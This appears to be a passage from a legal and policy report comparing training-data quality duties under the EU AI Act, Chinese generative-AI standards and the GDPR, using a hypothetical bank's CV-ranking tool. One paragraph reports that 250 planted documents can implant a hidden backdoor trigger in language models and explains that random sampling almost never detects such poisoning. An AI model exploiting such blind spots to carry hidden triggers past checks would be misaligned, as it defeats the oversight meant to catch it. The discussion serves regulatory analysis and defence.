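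Test sets deserve the most attention, because Article 10(3) covers testing data and the bank is responsible for its own test data under every reading of the article. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten famous test sets, using an algorithm to find suspicious labels and paying people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They published corrected labels and showed that the corrections could reverse the ranking of two models.

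Tests for language models have similar problems. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, contained errors such as wrong answers or unclear wording. Of the virology questions they analysed, 57 percent contained errors. They released a version with 5,700 questions that experts had rechecked. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT reviewed GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, removed 110 that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers to another 10. Two models that had each made 45 mistakes on the original test made 2 and 17 on the revised one, so errors in the test had hidden a large difference between them.

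Tests built on Wikipedia can also inherit its contradictions. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0 percent of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions and answers, conflicted with something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. So did 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, which tests whether a system can verify claims. The annotators who labelled those claims had read the evidence correctly but had not seen the article that contradicted it.

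Suppose the bank's test set includes an application from a well-qualified woman whom a recruiter rejected in 2019 out of prejudice. The label "rejected" correctly records the decision but is wrong as a measure of her suitability. Article 10(2)(d) requires the bank to state what its data are supposed to measure and represent. If the bank says "past decisions", the label is accurate but a poor guide to whom the tool should recommend. The label is an error if the bank says "suitability", and someone has to reread the application to find it, because comparing the data with personnel records won't reveal it.

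## What "complete" and "relevant" can mean without a single purpose

Whether a label is an error depends on what the bank says its data measure. Whether data are complete and relevant depends just as much on a stated purpose, which a pretraining corpus does not have.

Suppose the bank's data lack the end dates of some applicants' previous jobs, include nobody over 60 and never mention Maltese vocational certificates. Each gap makes the data incomplete in a different way:

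- incomplete records, where individual entries lack details such as dates;
- incomplete populations, where a group of people is missing;
- incomplete subject matter, where the data do not cover a topic that the system has to deal with.

Completeness can apply to records, populations or subject matter. Data engineers usually mean complete records, but Wang and colleagues point out that the AI Act also expects data to cover populations, which overlaps with representativeness. For a pretraining corpus, subject matter is the most important of the three, because a web page has no fixed list of details it should contain.

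### How a purpose gives the words a test

Article 10(3) requires data to be complete "in view of the intended purpose". A job application without employment dates is incomplete for a tool that calculates years of experience, but not for one that only checks for a driving licence. Likewise, a corpus that doesn't mention Maltese certificates may be complete enough for a Finnish bank's tool.

The purpose also limits what the bank may collect. Wang and colleagues see a tension between completeness and the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which restricts personal data to what is necessary. A bank that knows its purpose can usually satisfy both, because it can tell that it needs the dates but not the applicants' religion. Without a purpose, nobody can say which data are necessary.

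Relevance can be a strict or a loose requirement. Under the strict reading, every document has to help with the purpose, so most of a web corpus would fail if the purpose were ranking job applicants. Oh and colleagues describe a similar rule in the GDPR, under which researchers may not copy an entire Reddit forum just because some posts might prove useful. Under the loose reading, only the data set as a whole has to help, so almost any large web corpus passes for almost any use.

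The loose version fits Article 10(3) better, since the article refers to data sets and combinations of them. It also fits how language models learn, because text on unrelated subjects can be useful. For example, a football blog may help a model used in recruitment understand what an applicant means by having "coached the under-12s". *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus with many research papers and patents but little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. Small models trained on it did worse on tests of everyday reasoning than models trained on ordinary web text, possibly because of these gaps.

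### The purpose dilemma

If the developer states no purpose, nobody can judge whether the training data is complete or relevant. One cannot call a page about tides in Brittany irrelevant, or a lack of Maltese certificates a gap, without knowing what the model is for. Article 10(2)(h) requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance, but whether a gap prevents compliance also depends on the purpose.

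If the developer states every purpose, no corpus is likely to pass. Annex III lists about two dozen high-risk uses, including scoring exams, assessing asylum applications and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. If a corpus had a 90 percent chance of being complete enough for each of 24 uses, and those chances were independent, the probability that it was complete enough for all of them would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent. The true figure would be higher, because a corpus that is good for one use is often good for similar ones, but the developer would still have to cover asylum law, medicine and Maltese certificates at once. With a fixed training budget, adding data on one subject also leaves less room for others.

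The qualifier "to the best extent possible" applies to completeness but not to relevance, and even for completeness it helps only a little. A developer can say that it collected as much as it could, but the best mixture of data for a hospital is not the best one for a bank.

One can reply that the Act requires a corpus to be complete only for a particular high-risk use, and only once somebody builds a system for that use. The same corpus may then meet the requirement for one system and not for another, which is no stranger than a textbook being complete enough for one course and not for another.

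This reply is probably correct as a reading of the Act, and it works reasonably well for the bank. Someone could list the occupations, qualifications and career paths that the bank's applicants are likely to mention, and search the corpus for each. The bank would have to decide how many mentions are enough, but it could answer that question.

The reply is less helpful to the model's developer. If the developer only licenses its model, one customer may ask for more text on Maltese certificates and another for more on childhood illnesses. The developer can describe what the corpus contains but cannot certify in advance that nothing is missing. The main training run took weeks even for Olmo 3, so a developer is also unlikely to repeat it for one customer. Customers will mostly have to fill gaps themselves, by fine-tuning the model or giving it documents to consult.

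If a developer sells a general assistant without excluding high-risk uses, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. The same training data would then have to be relevant and complete enough for each of them. The purpose requirement may therefore encourage developers to exclude high-risk uses rather than collect better data.

### When other laws require removal

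Several laws require developers to remove material from a corpus or leave it out from the start. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the owners have reserved their rights in a machine-readable way. They can do this, for example, with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Owners cannot reserve their rights against research organisations that copy works for scientific research. A university may therefore be able to keep pages that a company must leave out, although Oh and colleagues consider it unclear whether these exceptions cover training AI models.

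Data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have data about them erased. Other material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to hold. Removing illegal material can leave a dataset almost the same size. In 2024, the German nonprofit LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images from a collection of more than 5 billion links.

Read literally, the duty of completeness conflicts with all of these laws. The obvious solution is to read "possible" as "lawfully possible", so that a developer does not breach Article 10 by obeying another law. This reading is convincing for illegal material. Copyright is harder, because a developer can often buy a licence for text whose owner has opted out. Whether it should depends on the purpose and the price. For example, a tool for emergency patients may need medical publications that a recruitment tool does not need.

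The qualifier does not cover representativeness, so a provider that cannot lawfully obtain representative enough data for a particular use should not sell the system for that use.

### What Apertus removed

The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of how much developers lose by respecting these limits, because its developers tried to do so and published their data, code and methods. The Swiss AI Initiative built it with the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus*, the larger of the two original versions has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens.

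Crawlers that respect robots.txt normally check it only when they visit a site. Many websites began to block AI crawlers in 2023, when their older pages were already in public data sets. The Apertus team therefore applied the opt-outs retroactively. It downloaded the January 2025 versions of the robots.txt files for the million English and million non-English websites that contributed the most text. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from every crawl since 2013. If the team could not find a file, it assumed that it could use the site. This step removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens.

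The team removed personal data much less thoroughly. Software searched for patterns typical of email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each match with a marker. This removes almost no text, but it leaves in names, home addresses and any information about a person's health or opinions. The team did not apply it to mathematics and code, where such patterns often match harmless strings.

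To remove toxic text, the team trained a classifier for each of nine languages and discarded the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents. A fixed share is crude because it removes the same proportion of documents from a language with little toxic text as from one with a lot. The team did not filter code, mathematics or two English collections that it considered clean enough, including FineWeb-Edu. Because FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the larger model's training, the filter removed well under 5 percent of the English text.

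A further measure left the text in place but aimed to stop the model from memorising long passages word for word. During pretraining, the software ignored about 2 percent of tokens when adjusting the model. To test this, the team put passages from old books into the corpus up to 128 times. When given the beginning of one of these passages, the finished model reproduced the rest no more closely than it did for books that were not in the corpus.

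### How Apertus compares with its peers

*Apertus* reports average scores on many tests, and the table gives them in percent for the larger version of the model and three others. The first two rows show scores before post-training, and the last two show scores after it. OLMo 2 is an earlier relative of Olmo 3 and, like Apertus, is fully open. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish their models' weights but not their training data.

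| | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Factual knowledge | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

(The Llama figures are for version 3.1 in the first two rows and 3.3 in the others.)

Apertus was about as good as its peers at understanding language, but clearly behind Llama and Qwen in factual knowledge and further behind in coding and mathematics. It did better in languages with few speakers. For example, it beat Llama 3.3 at translating between German and the six written forms of Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages.

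These scores do not show how much the removals hurt performance, because the models differ in many other ways. The Apertus team had not yet used reinforcement learning, which is known to improve coding and mathematics by having a model practise tasks and learn from the results. OLMo 2, with fewer than half as many parameters, also trailed Llama and Qwen badly in those subjects.

In July 2026, Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported a new version of the model that can also work with images and audio and is better at using software tools. But other developers have also improved their models, and *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited Apertus's competitiveness a year after launch, despite more than four million downloads.

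### The cost of opt-outs alone

Isolating the effect of opt-outs requires training the same model with and without the pages concerned. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with FineWeb-Edu in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. The opt-outs of January 2025 removed 8 percent of the dataset's tokens. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

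On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8 percent and the other 42.5, which is no real difference. The researchers also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4 percent of tokens, but the average was still 42.6.

One reason is that other sites republish so much. In the original corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a passage of 50 words with the New York Times. After sites that had opted out were removed, 0.267 percent still did. The model's accuracy on questions about the newspaper's articles fell slightly, from 28.9 to 27.5 percent. This is reassuring about completeness but less so for publishers, because opting out removes only their own pages, not the copies on other sites.

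The losses were larger in some specialised areas. The model trained without opted-out pages was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. Medical sites were among those that lost the most pages. Fan and colleagues therefore took a model already trained this way on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, once with the missing medical text and once without it. Adding the text raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. The same experiment with a model at an earlier stage of training showed no consistent benefit.

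So the same opt-outs can leave a corpus complete enough for a recruitment tool but less suitable for one that ranks emergency patients. The provider of the medical tool could try to fill the gap from other sources. According to Recital 68 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, shared European data spaces, including one for health, are expected to give developers access to such data.

The study probably understates how much opt-outs affect large developers. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, drawn from a corpus larger than they needed, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular content but not of having less text overall. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would also have 8 percent less of it. Small models may also be too weak to benefit from specialist sources, as the medical results suggest. Opt-outs may have become more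 common since January 2025.

### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues applied a much stricter rule than removing text whose owners object. They included only text that is in the public domain or whose owners allow anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. Their dataset, the Common Pile, has eight terabytes of mainly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, court decisions, computer code and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos.

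Even this rule does not guarantee that all the text is lawful to use. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant, and the team left out several large collections because it could not trust their licences. On ordinary web pages, an open licence may cover only a photograph, so the team checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept those whose licence covered all their content. It warns that some mislabelled text probably remains.

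The team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. On more than half of the tests, the 1-trillion-token model did better than models from 2023 with the same size and training budget, such as the original Llama, and it was particularly good at coding and academic knowledge. But Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. To reach even 2 trillion, the Comma team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

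A licence rule also changes the subject matter more than opt-outs do. Governments, scientists and programmers often publish under open terms, while people who write about their jobs or hobbies seldom think about licences. Among small models trained on equal amounts of text, those trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on FineWeb on school science and academic knowledge, but worse on most other tests. Patents are the Common Pile's second-largest source, but they are unlikely to make up for missing text about ordinary working life in a model used to rank job applicants.

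### What a bank could learn from an open corpus

Apertus and Comma show that developers can source training data with care for owners' rights and document it fully, although the resulting models know somewhat less and using only openly licensed data leaves much less to train on. In mid-2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's website described Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements", citing its treatment of opt-outs, personal data and memorisation. The project's newer website, *Apertus*, calls the same measures "responsible" and does not mention the Act alongside them.

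The earlier claim is plausible for model providers' duties under Article 53, which concern copyright and documentation. It would be wrong about Article 10, because none of these measures corrects a false statement or finds a missing subject, so a lawful and fully documented corpus can still contain nothing about Maltese certificates.

Documentation does make it possible to find such gaps. If the bank in Malta built its tool on Apertus, it could search the corpus for the qualifications its applicants list. It would also find that opt-outs are a minor reason for missing Maltese text. For most of the training, the Apertus team randomly discarded about two-thirds of the available Maltese documents to preserve the proportions between languages after filtering the larger ones. Opt-outs removed only about 4 percent of non-English text.

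No law required the team to leave those documents out, so a provider could hardly argue that including them was impossible. The choice was reasonable for a model that serves more than a thousand languages, but it leaves an avoidable gap in a tool that ranks Maltese applicants. The bank could still close part of this gap by training the model further on the omitted Maltese documents, since the original collection is public.

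## Quality duties in Chinese law and in the GDPR

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to pretraining data, if at all, only when someone builds a high-risk product on the model. Chinese law and the EU's GDPR already apply, whether or not anyone builds such a product. China requires companies to improve their training data and has set numerical tests for part of that duty. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and web pages contain a great deal of personal data.

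### What the Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since 15 August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt, so a Chinese bank could probably use an in-house tool to rank applicants without coming under the Measures.

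Article 7 expressly covers pretraining. Providers must take "effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required them to "ensure" these qualities. China softened its wording much as the EU did, but in three months instead of three years. The final text requires providers to improve their data but not to reach any particular level of accuracy.

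The Measures give no method for measuring truth or diversity. TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, published the first tests in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) (TC260-003). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, a national standard also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The table gives the tests in the national standard.

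| What the provider tests | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random, no fixed size | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| All data of one type, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| All data of one type, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The types of data are text, images, audio and video. A source can be a single website, a supplier or a whole open-source data set, so a website full of prohibited content could pass the source test as part of a large data set that is mostly harmless. The overall tests are stricter than the source test. If every source had 4.9 percent prohibited content, each would pass, but the corpus as a whole would probably fail.

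TC260-003 also required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose a model already on file with the authorities. This put the main check on the developer, which held the data, rather than on companies that could not inspect it. The national standard seems to have dropped the rule.

### What changed between versions

According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the 5 percent limit dates from an October 2023 draft that required providers to blacklist any source exceeding it. TC260-003 replaced the blacklist with a ban on collecting or training on such a source. The national standard kept the limit and both pass rates, but it requires a sample of 4,000 items for each type of data, whereas TC260-003 required 4,000 from the entire corpus. A company that trains on all four types therefore has to check 16,000 items.

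TC260-003 listed the tests among its requirements, but the national standard puts them in an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in the national standard's number means that it is recommended, not mandatory.

On copyright, providers were to look for the main infringement risks before training under TC260-003 and exclude any infringing data they found. The agencies kept this step in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) but removed it from the final standard, which has a general ban on infringement and requires a channel for complaints.

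The standard is stricter than TC260-003 about checking for personal information. Testers draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand contained personal information without either, a corpus would pass only about 2 percent of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰). Since web text contains many names, few corpora could pass unless the authorities interpret the other legal bases generously. Chinese law does allow reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public.

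### How much a sample of 4,000 can show

In the manual content test, a sample of 4,000 documents passes if no more than 160 fail. If 160 fail, the best estimate is that 4 percent of the corpus would fail, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A corpus of 10 billion documents could therefore pass with about 400 million failing documents, and perhaps as many as 460 million. The next table shows how likely such a corpus is to pass.

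| True share that would fail | Failing documents | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 350 million | 96% |
| 4% | 400 million | 52% |
| 4.5% | 450 million | 7% |
| 5% | 500 million | 0.2% |

The test distinguishes quite well between a corpus with 3.5 percent failing documents and one with 5 percent. However, TC260-003 lets providers carry out the assessment themselves, and a dishonest provider could keep drawing samples until one passed. If the true share of failing documents were 4.5 percent, the provider would have a roughly even chance of drawing a passing sample within ten attempts.

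The software test would cover at least a billion of the 10 billion documents, which leaves almost no sampling error. A corpus that barely passed would contain about 200 million documents that the software flags. But if the software misses half of all failing documents and never flags a good one, the number of failing documents is again about 400 million. The standard recommends keywords and classifiers for both filtering and testing the data. A provider that uses the same classifier for both will find almost no failing documents in the test.

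### What the tests leave out

A document fails if it contains one of the risks on a list. The list has 31 entries in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information";
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health;
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement;
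- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failings that matter only for services with special safety needs, such as medical information: gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness.

The source test uses only the first four groups, so a false but barely harmful statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" passes. Even for medical services, accuracy means consistency with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and a correct but unpopular claim might not match mainstream perception.

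A true document can also fail China's safety standards. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is a draft companion standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to CSET's introduction, safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light. The national standard likewise lists harm to "the national image" as a risk. Removing an accurate report of a protest for this reason would make a corpus less truthful and less representative.

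The four qualities in Article 7 do appear elsewhere in the standard, but mostly in rules for labelled data. Instructions for the people who write or label examples must help them produce authentic, accurate, objective and diverse data. Providers must check a sample from each batch and have the batch labelled again if they find inaccurate content. For unlabelled text, the main rule on diversity is that each language needs several sources, and two websites in a language would apparently be enough.

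### Enforcement in China

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under TC260-003, the provider supports this filing with an assessment report, which three responsible managers must sign. A provider that misses a threshold can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply, and the report's conclusion can be that the provider meets the requirements "partially". The authorities can also inspect a provider and ask about its data sources and labelling rules. Under the Measures, penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, unless another law provides for more.

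How strictly the authorities apply the data tests is unclear. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, started a campaign against AI misuse, including poor management of training data. By June it had reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, but this total covered many kinds of misuse. No penalty specifically for failing the sampling tests seems to be public. In the introduction to its May 2026 translation of the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

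The thresholds do not appear to have changed in 2026. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January promote the supply of training data but set no quality test for it.

### Where the GDPR's accuracy principle applies

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever decides why and how to use the data must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account the purpose of the use. Like Article 10(3) of the AI Act, this duty is qualified and depends on the purpose, but it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It could apply to the training data, the model or the model's outputs.

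Training a model on personal data counts as processing, as Oh and colleagues explain, so the accuracy principle covers a scraped page that falsely calls a named teacher a thief. A developer could reply that its purpose is to learn how people write, and that a false sentence is as useful for this as a true one. In 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, partly accepted this argument. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the task force agreed that the purpose of the processing was to train the model rather than to provide accurate information, but added that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate anyway. The argument is therefore weak for a developer that sells its model as a source of information.

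Even a developer willing to correct false personal data in its training set may be unable to find it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint that the commission handled. Someone had asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person, so it could not find every passage about an individual. It searched for the person's email address, found no match, and offered to filter their verified details out of future training. The complaint concerned access, but correcting a passage also requires finding it.

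Data protection authorities disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that it does not, because the model's weights only record relationships between fragments of text. If so, the accuracy principle cannot apply to the weights. That December, the European Data Protection Board said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case, depending on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. The Board's view is more convincing, since models sometimes reproduce training text word for word.

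The principle applies most clearly to outputs. If the Maltese bank's tool reports that an applicant lacks a certificate listed in her CV, the bank is using inaccurate personal data to make a decision about her. It has to correct the mistake, whatever the pretraining corpus contains. This duty applies well before Article 10 does.

### The complaints about ChatGPT

The best-known complaints are about outputs. In April 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for the group's founder, Max Schrems (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it could not stop the model from generating wrong dates.

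In a second, much more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has no such criminal past. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) argued that such outputs breach the accuracy principle. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

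OpenAI pointed out that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, from before it added web search. It also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a warning would not have helped Holmen much if a neighbour had believed the answer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that noyb considers the warning insufficient. The European task force had similarly concluded in 2024 that transparency alone does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

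Better training data might not have helped him either. noyb could not establish why ChatGPT produced the story, and a model can combine harmless facts into a false accusation that does not appear on any web page. Correcting ChatGPT's current answers may still leave false information in the model. noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that nobody can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

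### What regulators have decided

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to ruling on accuracy. OpenAI told the Garante that, before training, it had removed some categories of websites known for inaccurate or unreliable information (Garante, 2024). The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but for other breaches, such as failing to identify a legal basis for training. It treated the accuracy breach as continuing and referred it to the Irish authority, because OpenAI had become established in Ireland that February.

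On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction and held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to Ireland. The judgment therefore does not settle what accuracy requires. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision had been the only final one in Europe on the period of ChatGPT's launch.

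Both of noyb's complaints have also gone to the Irish authority. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024) showed the first complaint as pending after more than 18 months, and the Holmen complaint was still pending after ten months. No EU authority appears to have decided how accurate a language model's training data or answers about people must be.

Legislators may not provide an answer soon. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a Digital Omnibus separate from the one on AI. The proposal would make it easier to justify using personal data for AI development but would not change the accuracy principle.

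### Thresholds and principles compared

The two approaches cover very different flaws, as four examples show.

| Flaw in the training data | Chinese content tests | GDPR accuracy principle |
|---|---|---|
| A page places Australia's capital in Sydney | Passes | Does not apply |
| A page falsely calls a named person a murderer | Fails, if the tester recognises it | Applies |
| An accurate report embarrasses the state | May fail | No breach |
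| The corpus contains almost no Maltese | Passes | Does not apply |

With a numerical threshold, a company knows in advance what it must do. The practitioners whom Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of clarity about which checks and records would be sufficient evidence of compliance, and the GDPR does not provide it. But the Chinese thresholds are easy to check only because they measure something narrow, and a company can meet them even with hundreds of millions of failing documents.

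An open principle can deal with harms that nobody thought to list, such as an invented murder conviction. It has worked poorly against ChatGPT so far, and the cases show that a person with a strong complaint can wait for years. But much of the delay came from disputes over which authority was responsible, so the cases do not show that accuracy is too vague to enforce.

European regulators could combine the Chinese and GDPR approaches by testing random samples of training data for a broader range of errors. The sampling would be easy, but someone would first have to define what counts as an error in ordinary web text. The Chinese standard avoids this problem by testing mainly for content that the authorities want to exclude.

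## European standards for data quality

The EU has left it to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, to turn Article 10 into concrete checks. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is now writing one standard on data sets and another on bias. Both were still drafts in October 2026, fourteen months before the data quality duty starts to apply.

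### How a standard gets its legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supports an EU law and that the Commission has requested. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline.
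2. Experts whom the national bodies have appointed write a draft in the joint committee.
3. In a public enquiry, anyone can comment on the draft through their national body.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
5. The Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the citation has a legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards remain voluntary, so the bank with the CV-ranking tool could prove another way that its data are sufficiently representative. But it would then have to defend its own interpretation of "sufficiently representative", while a competitor could just show that it had followed the standard.

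The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on how companies manage data would support a claim of compliance with Article 10(2) on data governance, but not with the quality criteria in Article 10(3).

Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against a list agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law, so the standard on data sets probably can't settle whether the bank is responsible for a developer's pretraining corpus.

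If no suitable standard is available, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and give the same presumption of conformity. A missed deadline is one of the grounds for adopting them. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it was considering guidance to fill the gap, though this would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

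### Testing the dataset draft against a web corpus

The standard on data sets is prEN 18284 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, work began on 5 September 2024, and the standard will provide guidance and requirements for creating and managing data sets, with "metrics and methodology" for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It covers any data used with any AI technology, which would include pretraining text.

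CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts confidential, but Davenport's slides outline the June 2025 version. It had six main parts, some of which suit a web corpus much better than others.

The part on governance includes planning before data collection. A model developer can decide in advance which crawls to use and how to filter them, but it cannot plan for a use nobody has thought of yet, such as ranking job applicants in Malta.

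The part on raw data fits better, since extraction, deduplication and filtering are all ways of preparing it. But it also deals with poisoned data, which somebody has planted to make a model misbehave. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a corpus of N documents contains k poisoned ones, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes any of them is at most about

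P = n × k / N

If 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. A sample that gives a good estimate of common errors is therefore almost useless for detecting poisoning. For poisoning, the draft refers to the cybersecurity standard, which is also unfinished.

Pretraining text has few labels, so a developer would have little to do under the part on annotations. But language tags probably count as annotations, and some are badly wrong, such as those on the "Bosnian" documents in HPLT 3.0. The part on annotations matters more for post-training data and for the bank's old applications.

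The part on dataset release uses terms from ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard on transparency. "Release" presumably means approving and describing a fixed version of the data, not necessarily publishing it. Any developer could do this for a web corpus, but the description would help the bank only if the developer shared it with the bank.

Maintenance, which includes retiring old data, is harder. A developer can quickly delete a page from its corpus, but a model already trained on that page does not change until someone retrains or otherwise corrects it. A developer could therefore maintain its corpus well while customers still use a model trained on an older version.

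The final part covers the use of data sets, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. This presumably means that test questions should not just reword training material. A developer can search its corpus for exact copies of a test question, but paraphrases and translations are much harder to find among trillions of words. The bank has an advantage because the old job applications in its files have probably never been online.

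Neither DIN's description nor Davenport's outline mentions pretrained or general-purpose models. The outline seems to be written for an organisation that collects, labels and updates its own data. A bank that licenses a finished model could apply little of it apart from the rules on testing data.

### The bias draft and the international standards

The companion draft, prEN 18283, is about managing bias in AI systems. Davenport's outline includes examples of bias, requirements for managing it, a process for assessing data sets and methods for correcting them. It separates reducing bias in the data from reducing the impact of biased data. This distinction is useful for general-purpose models because the bank cannot rebalance the developer's corpus but can fine-tune the model or adjust the tool's scores.

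In June 2025, Davenport was still asking for help with the measures of bias. These are hard to choose because reasonable measures can conflict. If 40 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants are qualified, a tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants assesses each person correctly but shortlists men at twice the rate of women. A standard that only required providers to select and report a measure would let them choose the one that makes their system look less biased.

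The published international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, and includes an overview, quality measures and a process framework. The framework, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), covers "common organizational approaches" for organisations of any type, size or nature. This broad scope leaves little room for figures that suit a particular use. An earlier European report on data governance, CEN/CLC/TR 18115, adapted some of the series' measures, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*.

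The ISO/IEC 5259 series could also become a set of European standards. A public enquiry on the framework and the overview, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025), ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025. The Lithuanian consultation portal recorded no comments on either document. As of July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, did not list the series among the major European standards or drafts.

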